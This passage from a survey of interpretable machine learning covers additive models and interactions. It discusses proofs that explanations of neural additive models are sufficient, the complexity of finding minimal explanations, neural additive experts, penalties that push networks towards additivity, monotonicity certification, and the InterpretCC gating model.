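In a test, 25 people answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly with the conditional curves and 34 per cent with a curve and heatmaps from a conventional additive model. Most of the gap came from one of the two questions, about how long the passing hours would take to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. Participants scored 40 and 12 per cent on that question. Everyone used the conditional curves first, after practising with them on another model, so the order and the practice may have affected the results.

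The doctors had done well with heatmaps, but they read them one at a time. The bike-rental questions required people to combine a curve with heatmaps, which may be the harder part of reading a model with interactions. The two scores are not directly comparable because the questions and participants differed. Both bike-rental models contained interactions, so the test compares two ways of showing them and cannot measure how much harder a model is to understand with interactions than without them.

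## Neural additive models: what it costs to prove an explanation

The people in these experiments had to read a model themselves, but software can also search a model for an explanation and prove that the explanation is correct. The time this takes measures inspectability without depending on anyone's skill with plots, and it differs sharply between additive models and networks that mix their features.

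*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each feature of an additive model its own neural network. Each network turns its feature into one number, and the model adds these numbers to a constant. In a yes-or-no task, it predicts yes if the total is at least zero. The interaction order is one, but the sub-models can be large. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on the FICO credit data, with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units for each feature. Each network has 6,401 parameters, and all 23 have about 147,000, hundreds of times as many as the 2018 credit model.

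Unlike an explainable boosting machine, a neural additive model has no table of values to plot. To draw a feature's curve, software feeds sample values into that feature's network and connects the outputs, so the curve can miss a peak or dip between samples.

### Sufficient explanations and two kinds of minimum

For a set of features S to be a sufficient explanation, it must satisfy

f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every allowed z

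where x_S stands for the features fixed at their actual values and z for the values of the free ones. Bassan and colleagues let every free feature move at the same time, each by up to a chosen distance ε from its actual value.

Testing individual inputs can disprove this guarantee but cannot prove it, because a continuous feature has infinitely many values. A neural network verifier can prove it. The verifier calculates bounds on each unit's output over the allowed range of inputs, using the bounds from one layer to calculate those for the next. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the guarantee holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases.

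Suppose a lender's additive model has four features and a constant of −1, and approves applicants who score at least zero. One applicant scores 3.5:

| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest contribution in the allowed range | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Debt | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Account age | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Recent enquiries | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The approval is safe as long as the largest drops of the free features total no more than 3.5. Greedy search, a common method, starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If it frees debt first, that uses 3 of the 3.5 points, and freeing even recent enquiries would bring the total to 4. It therefore returns the other three features, and none of them can be removed from this set without breaking the guarantee.

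But a smaller set, the risk estimate and debt, is also sufficient, because freeing account age and recent enquiries loses only 3 points. No single feature is sufficient, because freeing any three loses at least 6 points. The greedy result is "subset-minimal", meaning that no part of it is sufficient. The two-feature set is "cardinally minimal", meaning that no sufficient set has fewer features.

### Why the search is hard in a mixed network

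A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a solution may take very long. One example is looking for an input that changes a network's prediction, since running the network once on a proposed input shows whether it works. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem.

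Finding a small sufficient explanation adds another layer. The task is to determine whether there is a set of at most five features that keeps the prediction the same for every allowed setting of the others. Even with the right set, one would still need to rule out every counterexample. A chess problem can have the same form, such as whether White has a move after which every reply by Black loses. Problems with these two layers form the class Σ₂ᵖ, or "sigma two P", and a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Under standard assumptions, solving a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem would take too long even with a device that answered every NP question instantly.

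*Model Interpretability Through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) proves that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks in general. The task remains hard for networks with only one hidden layer, which is enough to mix all the features. A finer analysis in the same paper still suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones.

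These results describe how the work grows in the worst case, so they do not prove that any particular network is hard to explain. But an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as features are added, because 23 features have 8,388,608 possible subsets and each may need a slow check by a verifier.

### Sorting instead of searching

In an additive model, each feature's largest drop is the same whatever the other features do. The algorithm that Bassan and colleagues developed uses this to avoid searching through subsets:

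1. For each feature separately, the verifier finds lower and upper limits on how far that feature could move the score towards the opposite decision. Several processors can do this in parallel.
2. If the ranges of two features overlap, the algorithm halves each range by asking the verifier whether the drop can exceed the midpoint. It repeats this until the ranges no longer overlap.
3. It sorts the features from the largest drop to the smallest.
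4. It tests whether the top half of the list is a sufficient explanation. If so, it tries a shorter list, and if not, a longer one. This binary search halves the remaining possibilities at each step.

For the lender's model, suppose the first limits on the drop are 4.5 to 6 for the risk estimate, 2 to 4 for debt, 1.5 to 3 for account age and 0.5 to 1.2 for recent enquiries. Only debt and account age overlap. Halving their ranges gives 2 to 3 and 1.5 to 2.25, which still overlap. Halving them again gives 2.5 to 3 and 1.875 to 2.25. These no longer overlap, so the order is clear even though the exact drops are still unknown.

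The algorithm then tests the top two features, the risk estimate and debt. If those are fixed and the other two vary, the score can fall from 3.5 to no lower than 0.5, so the approval stands. If only the risk estimate is fixed, the score can fall to −2.5, which would reverse the approval. The smallest explanation therefore has two features, and the algorithm needed only two checks of the whole model to find it.

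An exchange argument explains why the sorted order works. Suppose a sufficient set contains account age but leaves debt free. Swapping them frees a feature with a smaller drop and fixes one with a larger drop, so the new set is sufficient too. Repeated swaps turn any sufficient pair into the top two features, so if the top two are not sufficient, no other pair is. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so there is a single point in the sorted list at which the features up to that point become sufficient, and binary search can find it.

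With 23 features, binary search takes about five checks of the whole model, while greedy search takes 23. The sorting takes extra checks, but each involves only one feature's network, and Bassan and colleagues report that three per feature are often enough.

Additivity therefore removes the search over subsets, but the size of the networks still affects how long each check takes. For a worst case, Bassan and colleagues describe a network that takes one number, converts it into binary digits and tests a logical formula on them. With 20 digits, the network's curve has to encode the formula's result for 1,048,576 combinations. Finding the extreme value of such a curve is NP-hard. They use this construction to prove that finding the smallest explanation of a neural additive model can require solving several NP-hard problems, and that the number of problems grows at least logarithmically with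 the model's size. Routing each feature to its own network cannot remove this difficulty, because it arises within a single feature's network.

### How the method performed

Bassan and colleagues compared the sorted search with two versions of greedy search, one that takes the features in a fixed order and one that tries to free the least sensitive features first. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it.

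| Data | Sorted search | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Loan repayment, 20 features | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| FICO credit data, 23 features | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

The sorted search always finds the smallest set, so its running times are more informative than its advantage in size. It was much faster on two datasets but slower than both greedy searches on the FICO data. The averages come from 50 cases per dataset and leave out trivial ones, such as those where the explanation needed every feature.

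The size of an explanation also depends on how far the free features can vary. For the FICO data, the average explanation had 2.8 features when ε was 0.1 on the normalised scale and 5.6 when it was 0.5. An explanation may therefore be short only because its guarantee covers a narrow range.

Replacing each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced test values cut the average time on the FICO data from 318 seconds to 7, and the explanations shrank to 3.0 features. But the verifier could confirm only 25 per cent of these explanations, and 31 per cent of those for the loan-repayment data. The search frees as many features as it can, which often leaves so little margin that even a small dip between test values can break the guarantee. A smooth-looking plot of a neural additive model is weak evidence that the curve has no such dips.

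### Interactions bring the difficulty back

Sorting no longer works once features interact, because a ranking of single features cannot show which ones can safely be free together. Suppose a term lowers the lender's score by 4 if debt and account age both change, but has no effect if only one of them does. With a margin of 3.5, either feature can safely be free alone, but they cannot both be free.

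Refaeli and colleagues state that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard at some constant interaction order, as it is in a fully mixed network. Their proof has a gap because it starts from a logic problem in which one rule of limited length must mention every variable. That problem can have only a limited number of variables, so it is easy. The theorem is still true, and another construction proves it for order three.

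Consider a game with yes-or-no variables. A player sets n of them, and then an opponent sets the rest. The player wins if at least one rule on a list holds, and each rule has three conditions, such as "A is true, B is false and C is true". Deciding whether the player can force a win is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. An additive model can encode the game like this:

- Each of the player's variables becomes two features, a "true" switch and a "false" switch. Both are on in the case to be explained.
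- Each of the opponent's variables becomes one feature, with starting values that make at least one rule hold.
- The score starts at −0.5, and each rule has a term that adds 1 if its conditions hold. The condition "A is true" requires A's "true" switch to be on, and "A is false" requires its "false" switch to be on.
- For each of the player's variables, a pair term subtracts a very large amount if both switches are off.

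A sufficient explanation must fix at least one switch for each of the player's variables, because otherwise both switches could be off and make the score negative. An explanation with n features must therefore fix exactly one switch per variable, which means choosing true or false for each. It is sufficient only if some rule still holds whatever the opponent does. So a sufficient explanation with n features exists exactly when the player can force a win, and finding the smallest sufficient explanation is at least as hard as solving the game.

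The same result holds for pairs. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, their product equals the smaller of the two values that

ab + bc + ac + w(1 − a − b − c)

takes when w is 0 or 1. Giving each rule an extra free feature w therefore replaces its three-way term with pair terms. The worst case is thus already Σ₂ᵖ-hard at order two, the order of the pneumonia model.

In this construction, every feature has two possible values and every term fits in a table with at most eight cells, so the size of the sub-models cannot be the cause of the difficulty. Without interactions, software could find the model's smallest explanations quickly by sorting. The result is strong evidence that, for this form of inspection, combining features matters more than having many parameters.

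### Giving each term its own copy

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around the difficulty. One is to require a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. Under this guarantee, which they call strong sufficiency, the prediction must stay the same for every combination of values of the free features, even when the same feature has different values in different terms.

The paper's example has three yes-or-no features and two terms. The input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and the proposed explanation fixes x₁ and x₃.

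| Value of x₂ | Term for x₁ and x₂ | Term for x₂ and x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive for both values of x₂, so the explanation is sufficient. But strong sufficiency allows x₂ = 0 in the first term and x₂ = 1 in the second. The total is then −2 − 2 = −4, which no real input could produce, and the explanation fails. The stronger test is therefore safe but sometimes requires more features than necessary.

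The verifier can examine each term separately. For every subset of a term's features, it finds limits on how much the term could lower the score if that subset were free to vary. An optimisation program then chooses the smallest explanation twice, once with the optimistic limits and once with the pessimistic ones. If the two answers have the same size, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier narrows the limits and the program runs again. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the model's size, but each round still requires solving NP-hard problems.

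In tests on nine datasets, using models with terms for every pair of features, this method gave the smallest average explanations on four. On the FICO data, its explanations used 38 per cent of the features, compared with 72 and 78 per cent for the two greedy searches. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, they used 51 per cent, while the better greedy search used 40. An exhaustive search was also possible on a housing dataset with eight features. It found a true minimum of 1.26 features on average, against 1.57 for the strong method, so the stronger guarantee added relatively little there.

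### Keeping interactions in small groups

The other approach keeps the ordinary guarantee but limits which features interact. If every two features that share a term are linked, the links divide the features into groups, and no term contains features from more than one group. If the software treats each group as a single large term, each feature appears in only one term, so two terms can never use different values for it. Strong and ordinary sufficiency are then the same, and the method finds the true minimum.

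The 2018 credit model, whose largest group has four features, has this structure. A model with pair terms can easily lack it, because pairs that share a feature fall into the same group. Terms for a and b, b and c, and c and d put all four features in one group, and a chain of ten such pairs would link eleven. The number of subsets to examine doubles with each feature added to a group, from 16 for four features to 64 for six.

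With groups of limited size, Refaeli and colleagues found smaller explanations than both greedy searches on all nine datasets, and found them faster on seven. On the FICO credit data, the average explanation covered 21.1 per cent of the 22 features and took 12 minutes to find, compared with 55.2 and 62.3 per cent and 50 and 54 minutes for the greedy searches. Many of the greedy searches probably reached a one-hour time limit, which may explain part of the difference in size.

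The model with small groups was also slightly more accurate on these data than the one with all possible pairs, at 74.1 per cent against 72.5. Restricting the interactions therefore had no visible cost there. On a bike-rental dataset with 12 features, allowing higher-order interactions made the model more accurate but much harder to explain:

| Interaction order | Limit on group size | Accuracy | Average explanation | Average time | Cases solved |
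|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.9163 | 2.82 features | 4 minutes | Nearly all |
| 3 | 5 | 0.9180 | 2.90 features | 15 minutes | Nearly all |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9295 | 3.37 features | 58 minutes | 31.8% |

A model without interactions, fitted to the same data, needed less than two seconds per explanation. The figures for order four cover only the solved cases, which were probably the easier ones. Order and group size rose together, so the test can't show which mattered more.

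Refaeli and colleagues themselves chose the feature groups for these models. To test whether small groups also arise from data, they trained ordinary networks on two medical datasets, detected the strongest interactions and built additive models from those alone. The largest groups had three or four features, and the method explained every test case. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points on each dataset, but the test sets were small, so this was a difference of four patients on one and two on the other.

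All these guarantees hold only for a limited range of feature values. In the main results, continuous features could vary by a tenth of a standard deviation. When Refaeli and colleagues let continuous features in a heart-disease model take any value found in the training data, the average strongly sufficient explanation grew from 29 to 61 per cent of the features.

### Additive form does not make every explanation cheap

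An inspector might want more than the smallest sufficient explanation. *Additive Models Explained*, by Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, analyzes how hard several other explanation tasks are for additive models without interactions. The table compares its results with known results for fully mixed networks. "Easy" means a fast method exists, "hard" means at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP or coNP, and "counting" means as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is probably harder still.

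| Question | Additive, each feature has a short list of values | Neural additive, continuous features | Fully mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Easy | Hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| What is the smallest set whose change could alter the prediction? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Can this feature ever change the prediction? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
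| What are the Shapley values of a numerical prediction? | Easy | Counting | Counting |
| What are the Shapley values of a yes-or-no prediction? | Counting | Counting | Counting |

Additivity helps most when each feature has few possible values. Software can then find each curve's lowest and highest points by checking every value, whatever kind of sub-model produced the curve. Several of these questions are therefore quick to answer for an explainable boosting machine that stores 256 values per curve. With continuous features, a neural additive model keeps a clear advantage over a mixed network only in finding the smallest sufficient set.

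The type of sub-model also matters. If the curves are splines, which consist of simple polynomials, a computer can calculate their extremes directly, so the first three questions are easy even for continuous features. Two models can therefore route their features in the same way and still differ greatly in how hard they are to explain, which suggests that routing alone does not decide inspectability.

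The fourth question is hard even for a simple scorecard. Suppose one feature adds a single point and dozens of others add large, irregular amounts. The first feature can change the decision only if some combination of the others totals exactly one point less than the cut-off. Finding such a combination is NP-hard, even though anyone can read every number on the scorecard.

The cut-off also explains the difference between the two kinds of Shapley value. When the output is a sum, each feature's Shapley value depends only on its own curve, as Bordt and von Luxburg showed. A yes-or-no decision depends on whether the total crosses the cut-off, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. If the features have few values and the model's coefficients are coarse enough, an algorithm can group combinations of values by their total and count each group at once. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz therefore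 suggest dividing features into bins and rounding the coefficients, although either step changes the model slightly.

Barceló et al. similarly found no clear ranking between linear models and decision trees, because the order changed with the type of explanation.

### Computing time and human understanding

A reviewer of that paper for NeurIPS (2020), which published it, doubted that the difficulty of computing a minimum sufficient reason was a good measure of interpretability. The reviewer found it unclear why the set of features had to be the smallest possible. An applicant might learn more from six familiar features than from five obscure ones.

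An explanation can also be quick to compute but hard for people to use. A computer can sort the eight features of the apartment-price model almost instantly, but the people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output. For 20-feature parity, the only sufficient explanation is the full list of features, and no one can work out the rule from that list.

A correct explanation may convey little. In one heart-disease example, the model predicted that a patient had no disease, and Refaeli and colleagues' method found a strongly sufficient set of five features, including chest-pain type and thalassaemia status. Greedy search found a different sufficient set of eight features, which included the patient's sex but not thalassaemia status. Both sets guarantee the prediction, so thalassaemia status was not essential, but a doctor who saw only the first set might conclude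 that it was. Neither set shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

Shorter explanations may still be easier to use, but neither Bassan and colleagues nor Refaeli and colleagues tested theirs on people. An experiment could give doctors either the five-feature or the eight-feature set and measure how well they predict the model's output when one feature changes.

If a hardness result rules out any fast method for reliably finding the smallest explanation, a person who reads the model's terms cannot be expected to find it reliably either, however clear each term is. For example, someone could read every eight-cell table in the game model and still not know whether the player can force a win.

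The sorted search averaged 318 seconds per explanation on the FICO data. At that rate, a lender that wanted a proven explanation for every decision would need about 37 days to process 10,000 decisions one after another on similar hardware.

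## Training a network to be more or less additive

The architecture of a neural additive model rules out interactions between features, which makes the model quicker to explain but can make it less accurate. Two designs from 2026 make additivity adjustable. One starts with an additive model and lets features change each other's effects. The other starts with an ordinary network that mixes all its features and uses training to remove the interactions.

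### Several experts for each feature

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives each feature several sub-models, called experts, instead of one. An encoder turns the feature's value into a list of numbers, and each expert turns that list into a possible contribution to the score. A gate then weights the experts:

f(x) = β₀ + Σᵢ oᵢ(x), where oᵢ(x) = Σₖ rᵢₖ(x) gᵢₖ(xᵢ)

Here gᵢₖ(xᵢ) is the output of expert k for feature i, and rᵢₖ(x) is its weight. The weights for each feature are never negative and add up to one. Each expert receives only its own feature, but the gate receives the whole input, so all interactions between features come from the weights.

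Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data. The feature x₁ ranges from 0 to 1, x₂ is either 1 or −1, and the outcome is x₁ − ½ + x₂ sin(4πx₁) plus a little noise. Changing x₂ turns the wave upside down. Two experts for x₁ are enough to represent this, one for each version of the wave:

| x₁ | Expert A: x₁ − ½ + sin(4πx₁) | Expert B: x₁ − ½ − sin(4πx₁) | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
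| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.625 | −1.375 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.375 | −1.125 | 0.875 | 2 |

The gate gives nearly all the weight to expert A when x₂ is 1 and to expert B when x₂ is −1. The plot shows x₁'s contribution as a band between the lowest and highest expert outputs at each value of x₁, because no single curve can show it. When x₁ is 0.25, the experts agree, and x₁ contributes −0.25 whatever x₂ is. When x₁ is 0.125, its contribution can lie anywhere between −1.375 and 0.625. If the expert with the higher output has 75 per cent of the weight and the other has 25 per cent, the contribution is 0.125. A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers it combines, so the band holds for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. A neural additive model fitted to the same data produced a nearly straight line and missed the wave.

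The band shows how much a feature's contribution can vary, but not which other features change it. A feature can also affect predictions without this showing in its own plot. For example, exclusive-or equals 0.5 − 0.5 × s₁s₂ when its two input features, s₁ and s₂, are coded as 1 or −1. Suppose the two experts for the first feature return s₁ and −s₁, and the gate gives them weights of 25 and 75 per cent when s₂ is 1 and the reverse when s₂ is −1. The first feature then contributes −0.5 × s₁s₂, and the experts for the second feature can all return zero. The first feature's plot is a wide band and the second's is a flat line, although both features matter equally. A model with the two plots exchanged would make the same predictions.

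An inspector therefore has to examine the gate as well. Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature as the full explanation, whereas in a model with a term for every pair of features, the number of plots grows with the square of the number of features. But their gate has a separate block of weights for every ordered pair of features, including each feature with itself, so a model with eight features has 64 blocks. They also provide plots that isolate how two features interact through the gate.

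The exclusive-or construction also helps explain what the design can represent. Two experts can return C × u(x₁) and −C × u(x₁), where u is any continuous function and C is a large enough constant. If the gate makes their weights differ by v(x₂)/C, their weighted sum is u(x₁) × v(x₂). Sums of such products can approximate any continuous function of two features. Xiong and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough experts, the design can approximate any additive model with continuous pair terms as closely as desired. It can also represent interactions among three or more features, because the gate combines information from all the features.

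### Making the experts agree

During training, Xiong and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement among the experts:

λ × average of (gᵢₖ(xᵢ) − ḡᵢ(xᵢ))²

The average is over all training cases, features and experts, and ḡᵢ is the experts' mean output for feature i. If every expert for a feature returns 2, the feature contributes 2 however the gate divides the weight among them. When the experts agree in this way, the band shrinks to a curve, and if they agree for every feature, the model is additive.

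Xiong and colleagues prove that the experts' disagreement on the training cases approaches zero as λ grows, if training finds the best possible parameters. They also state that their additivity score never falls as λ rises, but their proof covers only the disagreement.

A feature's score is the share of the variation in its contribution that its own value explains. The model's score is the average over features, and 1 means fully additive. This average can hide a strong interaction. With the two experts in the table, x₁ explains only a seventh of the variation in its contribution. The other feature contributes nothing directly, so it scores 1, and the average is 0.57. Xiong and colleagues measured 0.60 for a model trained on these data with a weak penalty.

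On California house prices, a small increase in additivity cost almost nothing, but full additivity was expensive:

| λ | Additivity score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Xiong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on every dataset in their main comparison. Lower values are better in the first two rows below, and higher values are better in the others.

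| Data and measure | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | Neural additive experts | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, error | 0.559 | 0.492 | 0.451 | 0.443 |
| Song release year, squared error | 85.81 | 83.16 | 78.66 | 78.53 |
| Intensive care, 24,508 cases, AUC | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| Intensive care, 27,348 cases, AUC | 0.809 | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Income, AUC | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
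| Card fraud, AUC | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.978 |

The design roughly matches the unrestricted boosted trees in accuracy, but on the house prices its additivity score is then only 0.562. When λ is high enough to make the model fully additive, it has a higher error than the EBM without pairs. The setting that gives this accuracy is therefore different from the one that gives single-curve plots.

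Another experiment suggests that the gain in accuracy came from the gate. Xiong and colleagues built a version in which each feature's gate received only that feature. Its error on the house prices was 0.553, close to the EBM's 0.559. This version also had more experts and chose among them partly at random during training, so the gate's input was not the only difference.

### Penalising interactions in an ordinary network

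*The Quadrilateral Loss* takes the opposite approach. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, trains a dense network, in which every feature feeds every unit of the first layer, and adds a penalty for interactions. The penalty uses pairs of training cases, x and x̃. Swapping their values of feature i produces two new cases, x⁽ⁱ⁾ and x̃⁽ⁱ⁾, and the residual is

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾) + f(x̃)

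This is the interaction test with all the other features together taking the place of the second feature. In a model with eight features, one such calculation tests a feature against the other seven at once. The training loss is

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of Qᵢ²

where y is the actual outcome. At each training step, the software pairs cases at random and tests four randomly chosen features.

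Di Cecco proves that, if the features can take any combination of their values, the network is additive if and only if Qᵢ is zero for every feature and every pair of possible inputs. A penalty on mixed second derivatives would miss the interaction in max(0, a + b), because its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except where a + b = 0.

An earlier paper, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), used a different loss to remove selected classes of interactions from AlexNet, an image-recognition network.

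After training, Di Cecco measures additivity by averaging Qᵢ² over random pairs of test cases and all features. The table shows results for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained on California house prices. The dollar figures are root-mean-square values.

| λ | Average Qᵢ² | Size of the residual | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | $92,000 | $60,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | $27,000 | $61,500 |
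| 1 | 0.012 | $11,000 | $63,200 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | $3,200 | $65,000 |
| 300 | 0.00011 | $1,000 | $68,600 |

The weakest penalty cut the average Qᵢ² by 91 per cent and raised the error by about 1 per cent. Removing the remaining interactions raised the error more.

Every network in the table has 641 parameters and the same connections, so neither size nor architecture can explain why some are nearly additive and others are not.

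The penalty also made the plots more meaningful. Di Cecco drew a curve for each feature while holding the other features at their averages. Without the penalty, such a curve depends on the values chosen for the other features. The curves for income and house age hardly changed with λ, so these effects were already close to additive. The curves for latitude and longitude changed shape as λ rose and stopped changing only when it reached about 10. With a strong penalty, the network's curves agreed with those of four exactly additive models where data were plentiful.

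In tests with a larger network on six datasets, a penalty of λ = 1 reduced the average Qᵢ² to between 1.6 and 26 per cent of its original value. On the house-price data, the penalty raised the squared error from 0.282 to 0.328, still lower than a neural additive model's 0.388. On a small wine-quality dataset, moderate penalties reduced the error in all ten runs, which suggests that the unpenalised network had learned interactions that were only noise. The improvement was larger on data from 303 heart patients, where the penalty raised the AUC from 0.895 to 0.924, about the same as exactly additive models achieved.

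Choosing λ for accuracy alone can defeat its purpose. An automatic search for the most accurate setting on the house-price data returned a λ of about 0.06, a value that lost most of the network's additivity. Di Cecco recommends first deciding how much interaction is acceptable.

The strongest interactions under the penalty can differ from the strongest in an unrestricted network. In one run on the house prices, the average Qᵢ² fell more than 1,300-fold for latitude and longitude, but only sixfold for average occupancy, which had started with the smallest value. Across 20 runs on four datasets, the average rank correlation between the values before and after the penalty was only 0.25. Choosing pair terms by ranking the interactions in an unrestricted network may therefore give different terms from those a nearly additive network would keep.

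### Additivity by architecture and additivity by training

If a dense network behaves additively, people can read it one feature at a time without separate sub-models. Another of Di Cecco's models shows that even exact additivity does not require separate parameters for each feature. It runs one ordinary network g several times, each time with one feature at its actual value and the rest at their averages, and adds up the changes:

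F(x) = g(x̄) + Σᵢ [g(xᵢ, x̄₋ᵢ) − g(x̄)]

Here x̄ is the list of averages, and x̄₋ᵢ is the same list without feature i. Each term depends on only one feature, so F is additive whatever the network's weights are. Its squared error on the house prices was 0.376, slightly lower than the neural additive model's 0.388. This is still feature routing because only one feature varies in each run, although all the features share one sub-model.

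Unlike an additive architecture, the penalised network is not guaranteed to be additive for every input. Its measured additivity is an average, so there can be rare exceptions. An average Qᵢ² of 0.00011 could mean that every residual is about $1,000, or that one test in 9,000 has a residual of $100,000 and the rest have none.

The tests also cover only part of the possible inputs. Swapping features can produce unrealistic cases, such as a house with the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco, which would be in the Pacific. But each feature value still comes from the data, so the tests could miss strong interactions at other values.

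Research on monotonicity shows how far a trained tendency can fall short of a guarantee. A monotonic model might, for example, never predict a lower risk for someone with more previous offences. In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, Alif and Afrin (2026) trained networks to follow such rules on six tasks. On heart-disease data, a network trained without a penalty for violations broke at least one rule on 50 per cent of the range of possible inputs. Penalising violations at the training cases reduced this to 4.8 per cent, and also penalising them at random points from the whole range reduced it to 0.6 per cent.

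The most thorough method also searched for violations during training and penalised those too. It left violations on at most about 0.1 per cent of the range on every task. Yet when Alif and Afrin checked 51 rules on these networks, they found violations of 63 per cent of the rules and could not prove any of the others. The verifier had only 30 seconds per rule, so they might have proved some of the others with more time. Networks that were monotonic by design passed every check and were about as accurate.

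Verification can sometimes guarantee a property that training only encourages. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) alternates between training with a penalty and verifying the network over the whole range of inputs, and increases the penalty until the network passes. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) instead adds any points where it finds violations to those where the penalty applies.

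Additivity is harder to certify in this way because it requires Qᵢ to be exactly zero, whereas a monotonic network only needs slopes with the right sign. A more realistic goal is to prove that no residual is larger than some small number ε. A network with eight features would then always be within 7ε of an additive function. This bound comes from replacing a case's values with reference values one feature at a time. Each of the first seven replacements adds an error of at most ε, and the last adds none.

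Neural additive experts provide a guarantee between these two extremes. The midpoints of the bands define an additive model, and the full model never differs from it by more than half the total width of the bands. Software can also use the bands to find sufficient explanations. It assumes the worst case, in which every fixed feature contributes the lowest of its experts' outputs at its actual value, and every free feature contributes the lowest of its experts' outputs anywhere in the allowed range. If the total still supports an approval, the explanation is sufficient. Under this test, each feature's largest drop doesn't depend on the other features, so sorting works again. As with the strong sufficiency of Refaeli and colleagues, the result may include more features than necessary. A dense network trained to be nearly additive has no separate parts that a verifier could use for this shortcut.

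Someone who needs exact additivity can also convert the dense network after training. Di Cecco assigned each hidden unit to one feature, deleted the connections between features and trained the network a little more. The converted network's squared error on the house prices was 0.395, close to the neural additive model's 0.388.

At first, however, the conversion failed without any visible loss of accuracy. The training software used running averages of past updates, which moved some of the deleted connections away from zero. Di Cecco fixed this by resetting the connections to zero after every training step. The interaction test is therefore worth running even on a model designed to be additive.

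## InterpretCC: a gate that chooses which feature groups are used

*Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) introduces InterpretCC, whose gate can leave features out of a prediction entirely. In neural additive experts, the gate changes how much weight each expert gets, but every feature still contributes to every prediction. The "CC" stands for conditional computation, which means running only part of a network for each input. The goal is a short explanation for each person, for example that the prediction for a student used only regularity and video watching.

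### Two designs

The simpler design, feature gating, has two networks. The gate receives every feature and returns a mask M with one entry per feature. The second network, f, receives only the features whose mask entries are not zero, so the output is f(M(x)). The number of selected features can differ from case to case.

The other design, group routing, assigns each feature to exactly one group and gives each group its own network:

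f(x) = Σᵢ Gᵢ(x) fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for all the features in group i, fᵢ is that group's network, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight from the gate. If the weight is zero, the model does not use the group. The credit-risk model also had fixed groups, but it used all ten for every applicant.

Suppose three groups have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their networks output 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.74. If the gate drops every group with a weight below 0.2, the third network does not run and the output is 0.66.

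Dropping a group is a yes-or-no choice, which makes training difficult. Training adjusts each parameter based on how a small change in it affects the error, and a small change usually leaves a yes-or-no choice as it was. InterpretCC therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the gate's scores and turns them into values between 0 and 1. Swamy and colleagues use these soft weights during training, so every group's network can learn from every case. When the model is in use, it switches to hard gating, which sets the weights of unselected groups to exactly zero.

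The explanation lists the selected features or groups, with a weight for each group. It does not show how the model combined them, or whether a feature raised or lowered the score. An additive model's curves show both. Swamy and colleagues argue that f can be a black box without making the model less interpretable, because the explanation covers only which features f received.

### Where the groups come from

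Four of the eight datasets come from online university courses. The task is to predict whether a student will pass, using 45 weekly measures of behaviour, such as video clicks, from the first 40 per cent of the course. Swamy and colleagues grouped these measures in three ways. The first followed dimensions from research on learning, such as effort, regularity and proactivity. The second grouped measures that had been proposed in the same paper. For the third, they asked the language model GPT-4 to act as an expert learning scientist and sort the measures into logical categories.

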